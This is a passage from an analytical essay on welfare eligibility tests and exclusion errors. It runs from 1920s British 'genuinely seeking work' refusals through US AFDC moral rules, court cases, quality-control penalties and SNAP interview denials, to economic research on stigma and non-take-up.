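Only one of the ministers' answers gives both the number of refusals and the number of claims. Hansard (1924) reports that officials rejected 60,738 of 1,136,000 claims to uncovenanted benefit on this ground in the six months to May 1924, or about 5.3%. This rate is per claim, and people out of work for a long time had to claim repeatedly and could fail at any attempt.

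Steel-Maitland gave larger totals in Hansard (1927). Between January 1925 and 25 May 1927, the chief insurance officer disallowed 316,261 claims because the claimant was not genuinely seeking work, and courts of referees reversed 48,222 of those decisions on appeal. Local committees refused another 720,254 applications for extended benefit because the applicants were not making every reasonable effort to find suitable work or would not accept it. Together these were more than a million refusals before appeals. A person refused several times was counted each time, and the minister said that the number of individuals was certainly much smaller.

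The courts overturned 48,222 of the 316,261 refusals, or 15%. This is the lowest the success rate on appeal could have been, not the share of refusals that were wrong. The minister did not say how many claimants had appealed. If all of them did, the courts overturned 15% of the decisions they heard, but if only a quarter did, the courts overturned 61%.

The figure could overstate or understate the error rate. People who appeal probably have better cases on average than people who do not, so the success rate among appellants, whatever it was, would exaggerate the error rate among everyone refused. But some people with good cases will have given up because they were tired or ashamed or did not know how to appeal. The referees also applied the same undefined test, with the same burden of proof. Mrs May's refusal stood, so it counts as correct in the figures. The minister reported no reversals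 for extended benefit, which accounted for about 70% of the refusals.

By early 1929, the requirement that claimants be genuinely seeking work accounted for about half of all refusals at the exchanges. Between 15 January and 11 March, insurance officers disallowed 55,106 claims under it and 52,578 on all other grounds combined (Hansard, 1929). Courts of referees also reviewed people who had drawn benefit for 78 days. They recommended 14,783 disallowances, 14,504 of them (98%) for not genuinely seeking work.

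A Labour government took office in June 1929, with Margaret Bondfield as Minister of Labour. At first little changed. Insurance officers refused 69,290 claims on this ground in her first 18 weeks, according to Hansard (1929), and 69,410 in a comparable 17 weeks of 1928. Answers in Hansard for January and February 1930 cover longer periods.

| Four months ending | Refused as not genuinely seeking work |
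|---|---|
| 10 September 1928 | 62,501 |
| 14 January 1929 | 143,523 |
| 9 September 1929 | 95,403 |
| 13 January 1930 | 56,935 |

Refusals in the four months to January were 60% lower than a year earlier, although the condition was still law. The number of claims and the season account for some of the movement in the table. But refusals more than doubled within a few months in 1928, and the unemployed are unlikely to have become so much less willing to work in that time. Officials had probably changed how strictly they read the phrase.

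Parliament abolished the condition in the Unemployment Insurance Act of 1930. In June a member asked how many more people were drawing benefit as a result, and Bondfield said that no figures existed from which to make an estimate (Hansard, 1930). About 10,000 people who had lost benefit under the test and kept up their registration had applied again, but she could not say how many had succeeded (Hansard, 1930). Abolition was therefore a political decision. Members had questioned ministers about refusals for years, and a government more sympathetic to the unemployed had taken office, though saving money was a reason to keep the test. The government ended the test without knowing its error rate. The number of repeat claims that succeeded might have given a rough idea of it, but they were not counted.

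### Suitable homes in Louisiana

In the United States the strictest conduct tests applied to mothers. Congress created Aid to Dependent Children in 1935 for needy children who had lost a parent's support through death, absence or incapacity. It later renamed the programme Aid to Families with Dependent Children, or AFDC. The federal government paid most of the cost, while the states ran the programme and set their own standards of need.

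In the U.S. Supreme Court's *King v. Smith* (1968), Chief Justice Earl Warren traced the history of moral rules in Aid to Dependent Children. Earlier state pensions for mothers had usually gone to widows whom officials thought morally fit, and the congressional committees of 1935 expected states to go on judging moral character. Many states then required the child to live in a "suitable home", and often used this rule to disqualify children whose mothers had relationships with men. One caseworker made a mother sign a promise that read "I will not have any male callers coming to my home".

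Critics in the 1940s said that these rules disguised racial discrimination and pushed destitute mothers towards prostitution. They also pointed out that states cut off children's aid because their homes were bad, then left the children in those homes. In 1945 the federal agency in charge recommended abolishing the rules, and 15 states did so over the next decade. In the 1950s, however, legislators in at least 18 states tried to exclude children who were born outside marriage or had siblings who were. Three of the bills passed, but governors vetoed two.

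In 1960, Louisiana's legislature declared a home unsuitable if the mother had had a child outside marriage since she first received aid. The state applied the rule to past births, so the welfare department could find the families in its own records. In a single summer it removed 22,501 children from the aid rolls, of whom 21,364, or 95%, were Black, according to the Juvenile Law Center's *Structural Racism and Economic Inequality in Foster Care*.

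That percentage alone does not show how much of the law's effect came from biased officials, since a clerk who applied the birth rule evenly would still have removed mostly Black children if most of the births it covered were to Black mothers. But legislators chose that rule, and they had seen what such rules did elsewhere. Mississippi had removed children in the same way in the early 1950s. According to CYC-Net, a website for people who work with children, Florida removed 14,000 children in 1959, more than 90% of them African American. Under the CARIN criteria, the test was nominally about control and attitude but worked largely as a test of identity.

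Louisiana's removals caused a national outcry, although Florida's had caused none. In January 1961 Arthur Flemming, the outgoing Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, ruled that a state could not refuse aid to a needy child because the home was unsuitable if the child still lived there. The state had to keep paying while it tried to improve the home or find the child another one. Flemming objected that stopping the payments did nothing to protect the child from the home, but he did not forbid officials to judge mothers.

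States that ignored the ruling risked losing federal money after 30 June 1961. The Senate Finance Committee (1961) proposed giving them until after their next legislative session, and Congress accepted the ruling but postponed the deadline to September 1962. Congress also began to pay for foster care when a court had found the home unfit, so a mother's conduct could no longer end her benefit but might lead to the removal of her child.

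### Alabama's substitute fathers

Federal officials objected to versions of Alabama's suitable-home proposals in 1959, 1961 and 1963. In 1964, under its new welfare commissioner, Ruben King, the state instead redefined who counted as a parent, because federal law covered children with an absent parent.

*Smith v. King* (1967), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, reprints the state's "substitute father" rule. An able-bodied man, "married or single", became the substitute father of all a woman's children if he lived with her "for the purpose of cohabitation", visited her often for that purpose, or cohabited with her elsewhere. It made no difference whether he was related to the children or gave them any money. Officials testified that cohabitation meant regular sexual relations, but one thought the minimum was once a week, another once every three months and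 a third once every six months. A pregnancy or a baby under six months old was enough initial evidence of a substitute father.

County caseworkers applied the rule, and again the claimant had to prove her case. If there seemed to be a substitute father, the state stopped payments unless the mother showed that the relationship had ended. She could do this with a notarised statement from herself and the man, supported by two people "in a position to know". The state's examples were police officers, ministers, neighbours and grocers. She had 30 days to provide proof, or 60 at most.

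Between June 1964 and January 1967 the number of children on Alabama's rolls fell 22%, from 72,764 to 56,822. The district court attributed the whole fall to the rule, but the figure is a net change that also reflects families who joined or left for other reasons, and it omits mothers who did not apply because they knew about the rule. When the federal regional office rejected the rule in August 1964, it noted that the state had given restricting the caseload as its purpose.

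Federal officials neither approved nor stopped the rule. Their main sanction was to withhold some or all of the state's funds, which would have hurt the children still on the rolls. That may be why they continued to deal with the matter by letter until a claimant sued.

Sylvester Smith, a widow in Dallas County, had four children aged 9 to 14 and worked from 3.30 in the morning until noon as a cook and waitress, for $16 to $20 a week. In October 1966 the county stopped her aid because a Mr Williams was said to visit her at weekends, and officials told her to look to him for money. Williams had a wife and nine children of his own. He was not the father of any of Smith's children and was neither able nor willing to support them.

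Alabama's best argument was that unmarried couples should not do better than married ones, whose children got no AFDC if the parents lived together, even when the father earned too little. The state also argued that fewer cases meant more money for each remaining family, and that the rule discouraged births outside marriage. Warren answered the first argument by noting that a father at home has a legal duty to support his children, while Williams had no such duty to Smith's. The state could count money that a man like Williams actually and regularly gave, because it affected the family's need, but could not presume that he gave any. Congress had also accepted the Flemming ruling, so a state could no longer punish a mother's conduct by leaving her children without support.

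The district court had struck the rule down for violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, remarking that the punishment was directed against "needy children, not against the participants". The Supreme Court reached the same result in June 1968 on the basis of the Social Security Act alone. Neither court decided whether the rule was racist. The district court said that the plaintiffs' facts strongly indicated a design to discriminate against Black people, and that the rule had that effect, but it wanted a decision that would help every needy child. This made the judgment broader, but it also meant that the most obvious feature of the exclusions, their racial effect, played no part in the legal reason for ending them.

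Court action ended this test, and ending it cost money. In *Lampton v. Bonin* (1969), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, families challenged a 10% cut in Louisiana's grants. The state's welfare commissioner blamed the cut on a sudden rise in cases after *King v. Smith*, which had forced the state to pay families it had excluded. Louisiana was therefore still turning families away on similar grounds eight years after the outcry. The cut also supports part of Alabama's argument, because excluding some children had left more money for the others.

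### New York's twenty-one factors

The New York City Housing Authority, founded in 1934, had far more applicants than it could house, so it would have had to refuse most of them however fairly it chose. Its early managers wanted steady working families whose rent would pay for upkeep, and they worried that favouring the poorest would "put a premium on sheer lowness of income". They screened applicants for income, work, family status, rent record and social background. According to *A Carefully Selected Tenancy* (Leeds, 2023), the Authority formalised these criteria in 1953 as a list of 21 "moral factors".

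The list included drug addiction, unmarried motherhood and irregular work, and the Authority's staff checked people against it when they applied for a flat. Bloom, in *High-Rise Public Housing Is Unmanageable*, a chapter that disputes its own title, writes that the list barred many applicants and for over a decade kept the share of tenants on welfare much lower than in other cities. Families refused when they applied are harder to count than families removed from a roll, so the clearest evidence of the list's effect is who lived in the buildings.

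The argument for this test is that it helped preserve the housing. Bloom lists tenant selection, along with heavy spending on caretakers and repairs, among the reasons New York's towers survived when similar ones in St Louis and Chicago failed. Rent collection was close to perfect until the late 1960s. An applicant's record of paying rent bears directly on whether a landlord can maintain a building, but being an unmarried mother is only a proxy for whether she will pay, and a poor one if she has always paid on time.

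The Authority also used the list alongside segregation. For its first decades it placed families to match the existing racial pattern of each neighbourhood. Leeds notes that Black migrants newly arrived from the South generally could not meet the Authority's standards for income and character, which further limited where they could live.

In 1968 the Authority's chairman, Albert Walsh, gave way to growing political pressure. He dropped the most openly moral criteria and gave staff more freedom to admit people, while new regulations sharply limited evictions for behaviour. The Authority's tenants soon became much poorer. The white share of tenants fell from 29.1% in 1971 to 14.1% in 1974.

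Defenders of selective admission can point to that sequence, and Leeds reports Bloom's view that housing on this scale stays racially mixed only if it also keeps a mix of incomes. But white families had been leaving throughout the years the list was in force. Black and Puerto Rican tenants already made up 57% of the total in 1959, and about 1.4 million white New Yorkers left the city in the 1970s. In 2014, 46 years after Walsh's change, the Authority still ran more than 178,000 flats and had over 200,000 families on its waiting list, which suggests that caretakers and repairs mattered more than the moral factors in keeping the buildings in use.

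After 1968, New York City Housing Authority officials no longer asked whether a mother was married, but they could still ask whether her household was stable. *James v. New York City Housing Authority*, a 1985 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerned two rules about family composition that the Authority said it used to assess a household's history and cohesiveness. The relevant chapter of the Authority's manual dated from June 1969.

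### Goldberg v. Kelly

Under most of these tests, the claimant had to answer an accusation, but the state did not always let her do so before it stopped her benefits. Alabama let a mother seek a review only after it had ended her aid. New York City had no rule requiring notice or a hearing until a group of residents sued in 1968.

The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). It had 20 named plaintiffs, 14 on AFDC and six on Home Relief, New York's own programme. Two of their disputes were about conduct. Juan DeJesus lost Home Relief for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, without settling whether he used drugs. Altagracia Guzman said the city was threatening to stop her aid because she would not help it sue her estranged husband, and she disputed that the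 policy applied to her.

After the suits began, the city introduced a procedure. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed the doubts with her and could then recommend to a supervisor that her aid be stopped. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and she could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, payment stopped at once. She could then ask for a "fair hearing" before a state officer, and would receive back payment if she won. The rules required the state to hold this hearing within ten working days and decide within another twelve, but the defendants conceded that the state did not meet those limits.

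A majority of the justices held that a hearing after payments had stopped came too late. Justice William Brennan wrote that a benefit set out in statute was an entitlement for people who qualified, and that stopping it during a dispute "may deprive an eligible recipient of the very means by which to live". He added that someone with no income would find it harder to fight the decision. The ruling required notice of the reasons and a hearing before payment ended. The recipient had to be allowed to appear in person, testify, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she could find one. The person deciding could not have taken part in the original decision, had to rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and had to give reasons. Brennan thought written statements were inadequate because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case, and he did not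 trust the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against a recipient to present her side.

The city argued that stopping payment first saved money and staff time, because most people accept termination without a challenge. Brennan accepted that hearings would cost more, and that the city would probably never recover what it paid in the meantime to people who turned out to be ineligible. But he wrote that the city could reduce the expense by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well, and that the remaining expense did not outweigh the harm of cutting off someone who qualified. In effect, the Court required the city to accept a somewhat higher inclusion error in exchange for a lower exclusion error. Justice Hugo Black objected to this exchange in dissent. With more than nine million Americans on relief, he wrote, some were certainly on the rolls by mistake or fraud, and the government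 would now have to go on paying them money it had never owed. He found no such requirement in the Constitution and thought the majority was legislating.

Black was right that the ruling protected some people who had no claim. The majority did not estimate how many, and it had no measured rate of wrongful terminations. It cited an article on the difficulty welfare offices had in reaching correct decisions, and otherwise argued that a mistake does much more harm to a person with no other income.

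The decision did not restrict conduct tests themselves. A hearing could have established whether DeJesus took drugs, but if he did, the city could still have stopped his money for refusing treatment. Hearings correct mistakes in applying a rule, so they would have done little for Sylvester Smith, whose problem was the rule itself. If Williams did visit her, Alabama had applied its definition correctly, and a fair hearing officer would have had to cut off aid to her four children. Hearings also help only people who receive the notice and respond to it, which mattered more as agencies came to refuse people over missing paperwork. Claimants have since made similar due-process arguments against automated decisions.

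## Paperwork and payment-error targets after 1970

After *King v. Smith* and *Goldberg v. Kelly*, American welfare offices increasingly based their refusals on paperwork. In *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System* (1983), William Simon, a lawyer for welfare recipients in Boston from 1979 to 1981, recalls a woman who had to prove that her four children were enrolled in school. She had supplied letters from all four schools three times in six months, but the next request came in August, when one school's office was closed. She brought the missing letter as soon as the office reopened, but her caseworker said it was too late, and her cheques stopped.

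In 1969, the federal department in charge of welfare proposed that caseworkers accept an applicant's own account unless it was incomplete, unclear or inconsistent. Ten years later, Massachusetts was giving applicants a list of 30 documents that it might ask for. A typical applicant had to produce about half of them, which meant dealing with five or six other agencies, and then prove her eligibility again two to five times a year.

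Simon saw some good in the change. Claimants met less prying and moralising than before, and depended less on a caseworker's favour. But they also got less help, and many could not understand what the office wanted from them.

### How quality control worked

The federal government paid about 55% of the cost of AFDC and wanted to know how much of its money was paid in error. In the 1960s it began a system of checks called quality control. Reviewers re-investigated a statistical sample of the families a state was paying, using each family's file and a field inquiry, and compared the payment with the amount they thought correct. They then used the sample to estimate errors in the whole caseload.

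In 1973 the government added a financial penalty, saying it would stop paying its share of wrong payments above a tolerance of 3% for ineligible families and 5% for overpaid ones, according to GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress. The first national results put ineligibility at about 10%. Courts found the tolerances arbitrary, according to another GAO review, *Management of the AFDC Program*, and the government withdrew them. Congress later set legal limits of 4% of payments for 1984 and 3% after that.

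The main measure in this system is the payment error rate, the money paid wrongly as a share of all benefits paid. Suppose an office pays 100 families $200 each, or $20,000 in total, and six of the payments are wrong by $100. The errors come to $600, so the rate is 3%. If the office also turns away 20 entitled families, the rate stays at 3% because the payments haven't changed. But if all 100 paid families were entitled to something, the office has turned away 20 of the 120 entitled families, an exclusion error of 17%.

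The office can lower its payment error rate by refusing more people. If it demands extra documents and loses another 20 entitled families, including three of the six it was mispaying, it pays 80 families $16,000 and makes $300 of errors. That rate falls to 1.9%, while the exclusion error rises to 33%.

Federal rules came to require a review of refusals, but a much weaker one. Reviewers normally looked only at the file and asked only whether state policy allowed the reason written there. If the policy required a school letter and the file lacked one, the refusal counted as correct. The AFDC penalties also did not cover wrongful refusals or underpayments. Federal officials said the law let them withhold money only for improper payments. Simon found this implausible, because the department had read its powers over state administration at least that broadly on other matters.

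### What the offices did

In 1979 Massachusetts learned that its payment error rate was 14.9% and that it might lose nearly $5 million. About 41% of the error consisted of what Simon calls paper errors. The federal department counted every payment to a family as an error if the family's file did not show that its members had Social Security numbers or had registered for a work programme, even if the omission made no difference to the amount due. In Simon's experience, most of the missing numbers belonged to children too young for school.

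Social Security and work-programme errors were the easiest to fix. The state pulled every recipient's file and threatened to cut off anyone whose papers were incomplete, without first asking the other agencies whether that person had registered. Federal reviewers had attributed 71% of the Social Security errors and 96% of the work-programme errors to the welfare department. Many recipients who were confused or slow to respond lost benefits, at least for a time.

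Procedural denials rose across the country during these years. *Charles Dickens Meets Franz Kafka* (1989–90), an article by the anthropologist Anna Lou Dehavenon, brings together much of the evidence. She cites research by Timothy Casey and Mary Mannix showing that procedural denials rose roughly 300% between 1972 and 1984, when they made up about half of all AFDC denials. In their 1989 article, Casey and Mannix estimated that at least two-thirds of these procedural denials fell on eligible families.

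Dehavenon made her own estimate for New York City from the city's published totals, which cover AFDC and the local relief programme together.

| | 1975 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly caseload | 330,377 | 386,654 | +17% |
| Cases closed for procedural reasons | 72,660 | 191,280 | +163% |
| Closed cases reopened | 64,800 | 181,590 | +180% |

She reasoned that families who were still eligible would usually reapply, so wrongful closings should lead to later reopenings. After adjusting for caseload growth, she found about 62 extra reopenings for every 100 extra closings of any kind. She concluded that roughly three-fifths of the families whose cases were closed for procedural reasons were still eligible.

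This method is rough because some families will have lost their aid correctly and come back after a job ended, while others were eligible but never returned. New York was also close to bankruptcy in the mid-1970s, when most of the increase in closings happened, so it had its own reasons to cut the rolls. But other evidence points the same way. New York State found that 39% of procedurally closed cases reopened within a month and 71% within six months. In Michigan, officials checked families who had lost aid for not returning a monthly form and found that 93.7% had been eligible when their cases closed.

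Appeals also went heavily against the offices. Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky, in *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy* (1983), found that hearings in Boston in 1980 reversed 80% of the procedural denials they considered. As with the British appeals of the 1920s, that figure probably overstates the error rate among all denials. Few people reached a hearing. Dehavenon surveyed New York families who had asked charities for emergency food, an unusually desperate group, and found that 29% of those whose cases had closed for procedural reasons had sought a hearing. Only 16% had kept their benefits in the meantime, which in New York required a request within ten days of the notice.

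It is harder to show that the penalties caused the procedural denials. In the most direct comparison, procedural rejections between 1981 and 1984 were 15 times as likely in AFDC as in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for aged, blind and disabled people that had no such penalties. The two programmes served different people, and different levels of government ran them, so the penalties may explain only part of this gap. The Massachusetts campaign is better evidence of cause, because the state began it in direct response to a threatened penalty.

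The lawyer Gary Blasi (1987–88) argued that politicians who could not openly cut aid to poor children could get the same result through apparently neutral operations such as quality control. He may have been too suspicious of their motives, but nobody had to vote for the refusals in Boston, and it would have been hard to find an official who had decided that those families should get less.

### The case for accuracy

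The government had good reason to measure payment errors. In 1973, federal reviewers found errors in 41% of AFDC cases and 17% of spending. Errors on that scale waste money meant for people in need and can cost a programme public support. In 1978 a member of Congress proposed cutting the department's budget by $1 billion, arguing that it paid at least that much in error. GAO's *Managing Welfare* (1986) reported that by 1984 error rates in AFDC, Medicaid and food stamps had fallen to nearly half their original levels, though AFDC and food stamps still misspent almost $2 billion a year. In its earlier review of AFDC, GAO had concluded that states probably needed some financial incentive to reduce errors.

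Some of the improvement was not real. Measured AFDC overpayments fell from 11.2% to 8.7% of spending between 1975 and 1977, and one analysis that Simon cites attributed half of the fall to reviewers having more cases each, which left them less time to find errors. GAO pointed out in 1980 that the penalties also gave states a reason to look less hard. Simpler rules probably accounted for another part of the decline, and those were a real gain, at least for accuracy.

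The savings were also modest. A study of 15 states by the accountants Touche Ross found that quality control had saved about $80 million more than it cost between 1973 and 1976, though only nine of the states had net savings. AFDC was spending $7 billion to $10 billion a year at the time. Simon thought the published error rates had mostly confirmed the public's hostile opinions of recipients and officials. Lower rates might eventually have improved those opinions, but by 1986 only five states met the 3% limit.

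Refusing eligible people also saves money, which makes it easy to mistake for efficiency. In the late 1980s the National Academy of Sciences recommended that penalties cover wrongful denials and underpayments as well as overpayments. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice, a legal group that represents claimants, had sent it studies estimating that quality control caused one million eligible families a year to be denied AFDC. Congress made only modest changes to the food stamp rules in 1988.

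### Missed interviews in SNAP

The food stamp programme, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), still works on the same principle. Its payment error rate counts underpayments but not wrongful refusals, which federal officials report separately in a case and procedural error rate. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) explains that even this second rate misses applicants who cannot get through to the office for the required interview, because the office records that they failed to complete it and the refusal counts as proper.

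Federal rules require the interview, although the statute does not. Officials have called it "critically important to the certification process", according to Fortune (2024), and it can catch mistakes about income or household size that would otherwise become payment errors. It also leads to many refusals. Fortune cites a review of Los Angeles County records in which the office refused 31% of applicants for missing the interview and 6% for not meeting the eligibility rules. Michigan Capitol Confidential (2026) found from state records that 82,547 of the 259,311 applications Michigan denied in 2025 had no interview within 30 days.

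Missouri required SNAP applicants to telephone the state for an interview, and about half of all denials were for not completing one. Three residents and an advocacy group sued. One resident, Andrew Dallas, had called ten times in three days. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled for them in *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024). The judge wrote that the denials were "not based on the applicant's eligibility" but on the failings of the department's process, KCUR (2024), a public radio station, reported. A year later he found no progress. The average wait on the interview line in March 2025 was over 49 minutes, and the system had turned away 50,488 calls before they reached the queue, according to NCLEJ's *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*.

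*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) models these queues using call records from the lawsuit. Managers often set staffing with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back. But people who need food do call back, so today's hang-ups add to tomorrow's queue. One Missouri centre had 52 staff who spent about 22 minutes on each call, so it could answer roughly 1,280 calls in a nine-hour day. It received about 2,930. In the model, only about 620 of those calls came from new applicants, and the rest from people calling back or renewing their benefits.

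Once a centre is overloaded, the model gives a simple result:

Applicants lost per day = new applicants per day − (successful calls per day ÷ successful calls needed per recipient)

Each recipient needs more than one successful call, because SNAP requires another interview at every renewal. If recipients need an average of 2.5 successful calls and staff complete 1,000 a day, the centre has room for 400 new people a day. If 600 apply, it loses the other 200. Daw and colleagues treat this loss as a minimum for procedural denials, since it leaves out people who are still dialling when their 30 days run out.

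Frequent renewals therefore take staff time away from new applicants. States also use them to try to reduce payment errors. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, reported in 2026 that some states were shortening the period between renewals and asking for more documents, under a 2025 law that charges them according to their error rates.

According to the Erlang-A model, the centre with 52 staff needs 125 people to keep the average wait under a minute. According to the model that includes repeat calls, it needs 194. If the state hired nobody, it would have to shorten each call by 75% to bring the wait below two minutes, which would leave about five and a half minutes to go through a household's finances. With 50 more staff, it would have to halve the length of each call. These figures are approximate because the records do not show how many callers gave up for good,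 so Daw and colleagues had to try a range of plausible values.

They say that many people who miss out in this way are eligible, but do not estimate how many. Once an office closes an application for a missed interview, nobody finishes checking it. They cite a field experiment in Los Angeles that let applicants call for an interview when it suited them. Approvals rose by 6%, so at least some of the people refused under the usual procedure were eligible. Fortune reports that among working families and college applicants in California, missed interviews shut out as many as 40% of those otherwise eligible. This figure is an exclusion error, so it does not show what share of the people refused were eligible.

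The AFDC estimate of two-thirds or more probably does not apply directly to new SNAP applicants, because it included many families whom an office had already found eligible, while a new applicant may never have qualified. Michigan wrongly turned away about 20,600 households in 2025 if only a quarter of the applicants it refused because they had not been interviewed were entitled to benefits, and about 55,000 if two-thirds were.

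## Stigma and people who do not claim: studies from 1983 to now

Missouri and Michigan turned away applicants for missing an interview, but many entitled people never apply. *Welfare Stigma in the Lab* (Friedrichsen, König and Schmacker, 2017) cites official figures showing that about 38% of Americans eligible for Supplemental Security Income do not claim it. It also cites an estimate that for every three Germans on welfare, another two or three are entitled but go without, which puts German take-up between 50% and 60%. Since no agency refused these people, researchers have had to infer how far ignorance, hassle and shame each keep them from applying.

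### Moffitt's model

In 1983 the economist Robert Moffitt treated staying off welfare as a choice that a sensible person might make. In his model, a person claims only if

U(Y + γB) − U(Y) > φ

Y is the person's income without the benefit and B is the benefit. U converts money into satisfaction, and each extra dollar adds a little less than the one before. γ is the value of a dollar of benefit compared with a dollar of other income, so it is below 1 if people enjoy welfare money less than wages. φ is the fixed loss of satisfaction from being on the programme, whatever the size of the payment.

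Suppose U is the square root of income and φ is 1.5. If a woman has $100 a week and values a $44 benefit in full, claiming it raises U from √100 = 10 to √144 = 12. The gain of 2 is more than φ, so she claims. If the benefit were $21, she would gain only 1 and would not claim. A woman with $400 a week would gain about 1.07 from the $44, so she would not claim either. If the first woman valued each welfare dollar at 50 cents, her gain from the $44 would fall to about 1.05, and she would not claim.

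Moffitt fitted the model to AFDC and found evidence of the fixed cost but little sign that γ was below 1. People seemed to mind being on welfare, but no more when the cheque was bigger. This would help explain why small benefits often go unclaimed.

Moffitt called φ stigma, but a bus fare, a morning's lost wages or a list of 30 documents would also be a fixed cost and would affect the decision to claim in the same way. Friedrichsen and colleagues make this objection to later studies that inferred stigma from the fact that people claim large benefits more often than small ones. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2025) write in *Stigma in Welfare Programs* that most economists have followed Moffitt in attributing to stigma whatever part of non-claiming they could not otherwise explain. Estimates made this way count the effects of any unmeasured obstacle as stigma.

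Manchester and Mumford (2011), in *How Costly is Welfare Stigma?*, tried to separate the psychological costs of taking part in welfare programmes from the time costs. They modelled people's decisions about work, food stamps and WIC, a food programme for pregnant women, new mothers and young children. They estimated that the psychological costs were on average four times the time costs. In an earlier version of the paper, they had described the psychological costs as "at least as large". The size of this change suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the model's design. The psychological costs may also include confusion, since the researchers inferred them from people's behaviour and did not observe them.

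### Do burdens keep out the right people?

Some economists have argued that the burden of claiming a benefit can help direct it to the people it is meant for. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, started from the problem that a government cannot see who is unable to earn, and some people who could earn more will cut their hours to qualify for help. MIT's *Section Handout #11* (2002), a teaching note on the article, calls these people "impostors". Because their time is worth more, a tedious application may discourage them more than it does the intended recipients.

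Suppose a benefit is worth $40 and the agency makes every applicant queue for two hours. Someone who can earn $30 an hour loses $60 by queuing and stays away. Someone who can earn $8 an hour loses $16 and joins the queue. The queue produces nothing, but it lets the agency sort the two people without questioning them. Economists call such a burden an ordeal, and the workhouse of 1834 was a harsher example.

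If a difficult form replaces the queue, the first person fills it in within an hour, at a cost of $30, and claims. The second reads badly, needs six hours, at a cost of $48, and gives up, so the ordeal has kept out the wrong person. Deshpande and Li (2019) prove in an appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?* that the assumptions behind Nichols and Zeckhauser's conclusion can produce the opposite one if applying takes mental effort instead of time, because the people least able to earn may also find the form hardest. Whether an ordeal helps therefore depends on the ordeal and the people applying.

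Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, ran an experiment with 30,000 elderly Americans who were probably eligible for SNAP but not enrolled. They told one group that they were likely to qualify, told a second group the same thing and offered help with the application, and left a third group alone. Over the next nine months, 6% of the group left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those given only the information and 18% of those also offered help.

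The people who enrolled because of the letters or the help were entitled to smaller benefits, and were less sick, than those who enrolled unprompted. This supports Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument that barriers to claiming keep out somewhat less needy people. But their argument also assumes that those people had weighed up the benefit and decided it was not worth the bother. Information nearly doubled enrolment, so many of them had probably never made that calculation. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think that needier people may also make bigger mistakes about claiming, in which case the letters and the help did most for the people who lost least by their mistakes. Everyone who enrolled was eligible under the programme's rules, so leaving them out had been an exclusion error, though a less serious one than leaving out someone sicker and poorer.

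Deshpande and Li studied what happens when help disappears. The Social Security Administration closed some of its field offices, where staff help people to apply for disability benefits, and the timing of the closures was effectively random. In the surrounding areas applications fell by 10% and the number of new recipients fell by 16%. Per zip code and quarter, Deshpande and Li report 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals. From those figures one can work out roughly how well the burden sorted people. Before a closure a zip code must have produced about 33 applications and 16 approvals a quarter, so about half of all applicants succeeded. Of the applications that vanished, about four in five would have succeeded. (Some of the lost approvals may belong to people who still applied but did worse without help, which would lower that figure.)

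The office closures removed mostly good claims, whereas an ordeal that worked as Nichols and Zeckhauser hoped would have removed mostly hopeless ones. The closures most affected people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions, rather than the most severely disabled. Crowding at the remaining offices seems to have mattered more than the longer journey, much as repeat callers crowded out new applicants on Missouri's telephone lines.

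The two results conflict less than they appear to. Both groups of researchers found that burdens kept out people who met the rules. They differ over whether those people were worse off or better off than the ones who got through, and the answer may depend on the programme, since a disability application requires much more of an applicant than most. Stigma could also serve as an ordeal that screens out impostors, if they felt more shame than people in real need. Manchester and Mumford found in an earlier version of their paper that the psychological costs were not distributed in a way that would screen people effectively.

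### Letters about tax credits and rent

Field experiments can separate shame from ignorance as reasons for not claiming by sending people letters that differ in only one respect. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, ran such an experiment with the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. They wrote to 35,050 people who had filed a tax return but had not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. These people had already ignored one notice and had left a total of $26 million unclaimed, or about $740 each.

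A second letter led many more of them to claim. A simpler letter did better still, and so did one that showed more prominently how much money was at stake. Letters intended to reduce stigma, or to ease worries about audits or the effort of applying, did not increase claims in this way. Bhargava and Manoli concluded that people did not claim largely because they did not know about the credit or did not understand it.

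Their stigma letter presented the credit as earned through hard work rather than as welfare, which in CARIN terms is an appeal to reciprocity. Friedrichsen and colleagues were not surprised that it failed, because hardly anyone can see who has received the credit. There was therefore little stigma to remove, and a new headline on a private letter would not change what other people could infer about a claimant. If so, the null result is evidence about tax credits but not about food stamps or public housing. One line in a letter may also be too weak a treatment to change how anyone feels about welfare.

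*It's Not Your Fault* (Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2022) reports two later experiments, which found that wording can matter. The experiments covered 117,073 people in total and tested messages about emergency rental assistance, which American cities expanded during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some people received information about the programme. Others received the same information in slightly different words, chosen to make needing help seem less shameful. According to the research team's account in The Conversation, the first experiment covered about 25,000 presumed renters, and the housing departments of Denver and Austin were partners.

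A plain message giving only information raised requests for an application by 52% compared with no message. In the published version, Lasky-Fink and Linos reported that gentler wording raised requests by about another 18% over the plain message. For every 100 people who would have asked for an application without a message, about 152 asked after the plain message and about 179 after the reworded one. Roughly a third of the total gain came from the wording, which cost nothing extra to send.

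According to Harvard Kennedy School, the new wording raised engagement with the message by 36%, requests by 18% and completed applications by about 11%. This shrinking effect would be expected if shame keeps some people from starting and the form stops others later. Lasky-Fink and Linos tentatively suggest that the effects were larger for renters of colour.

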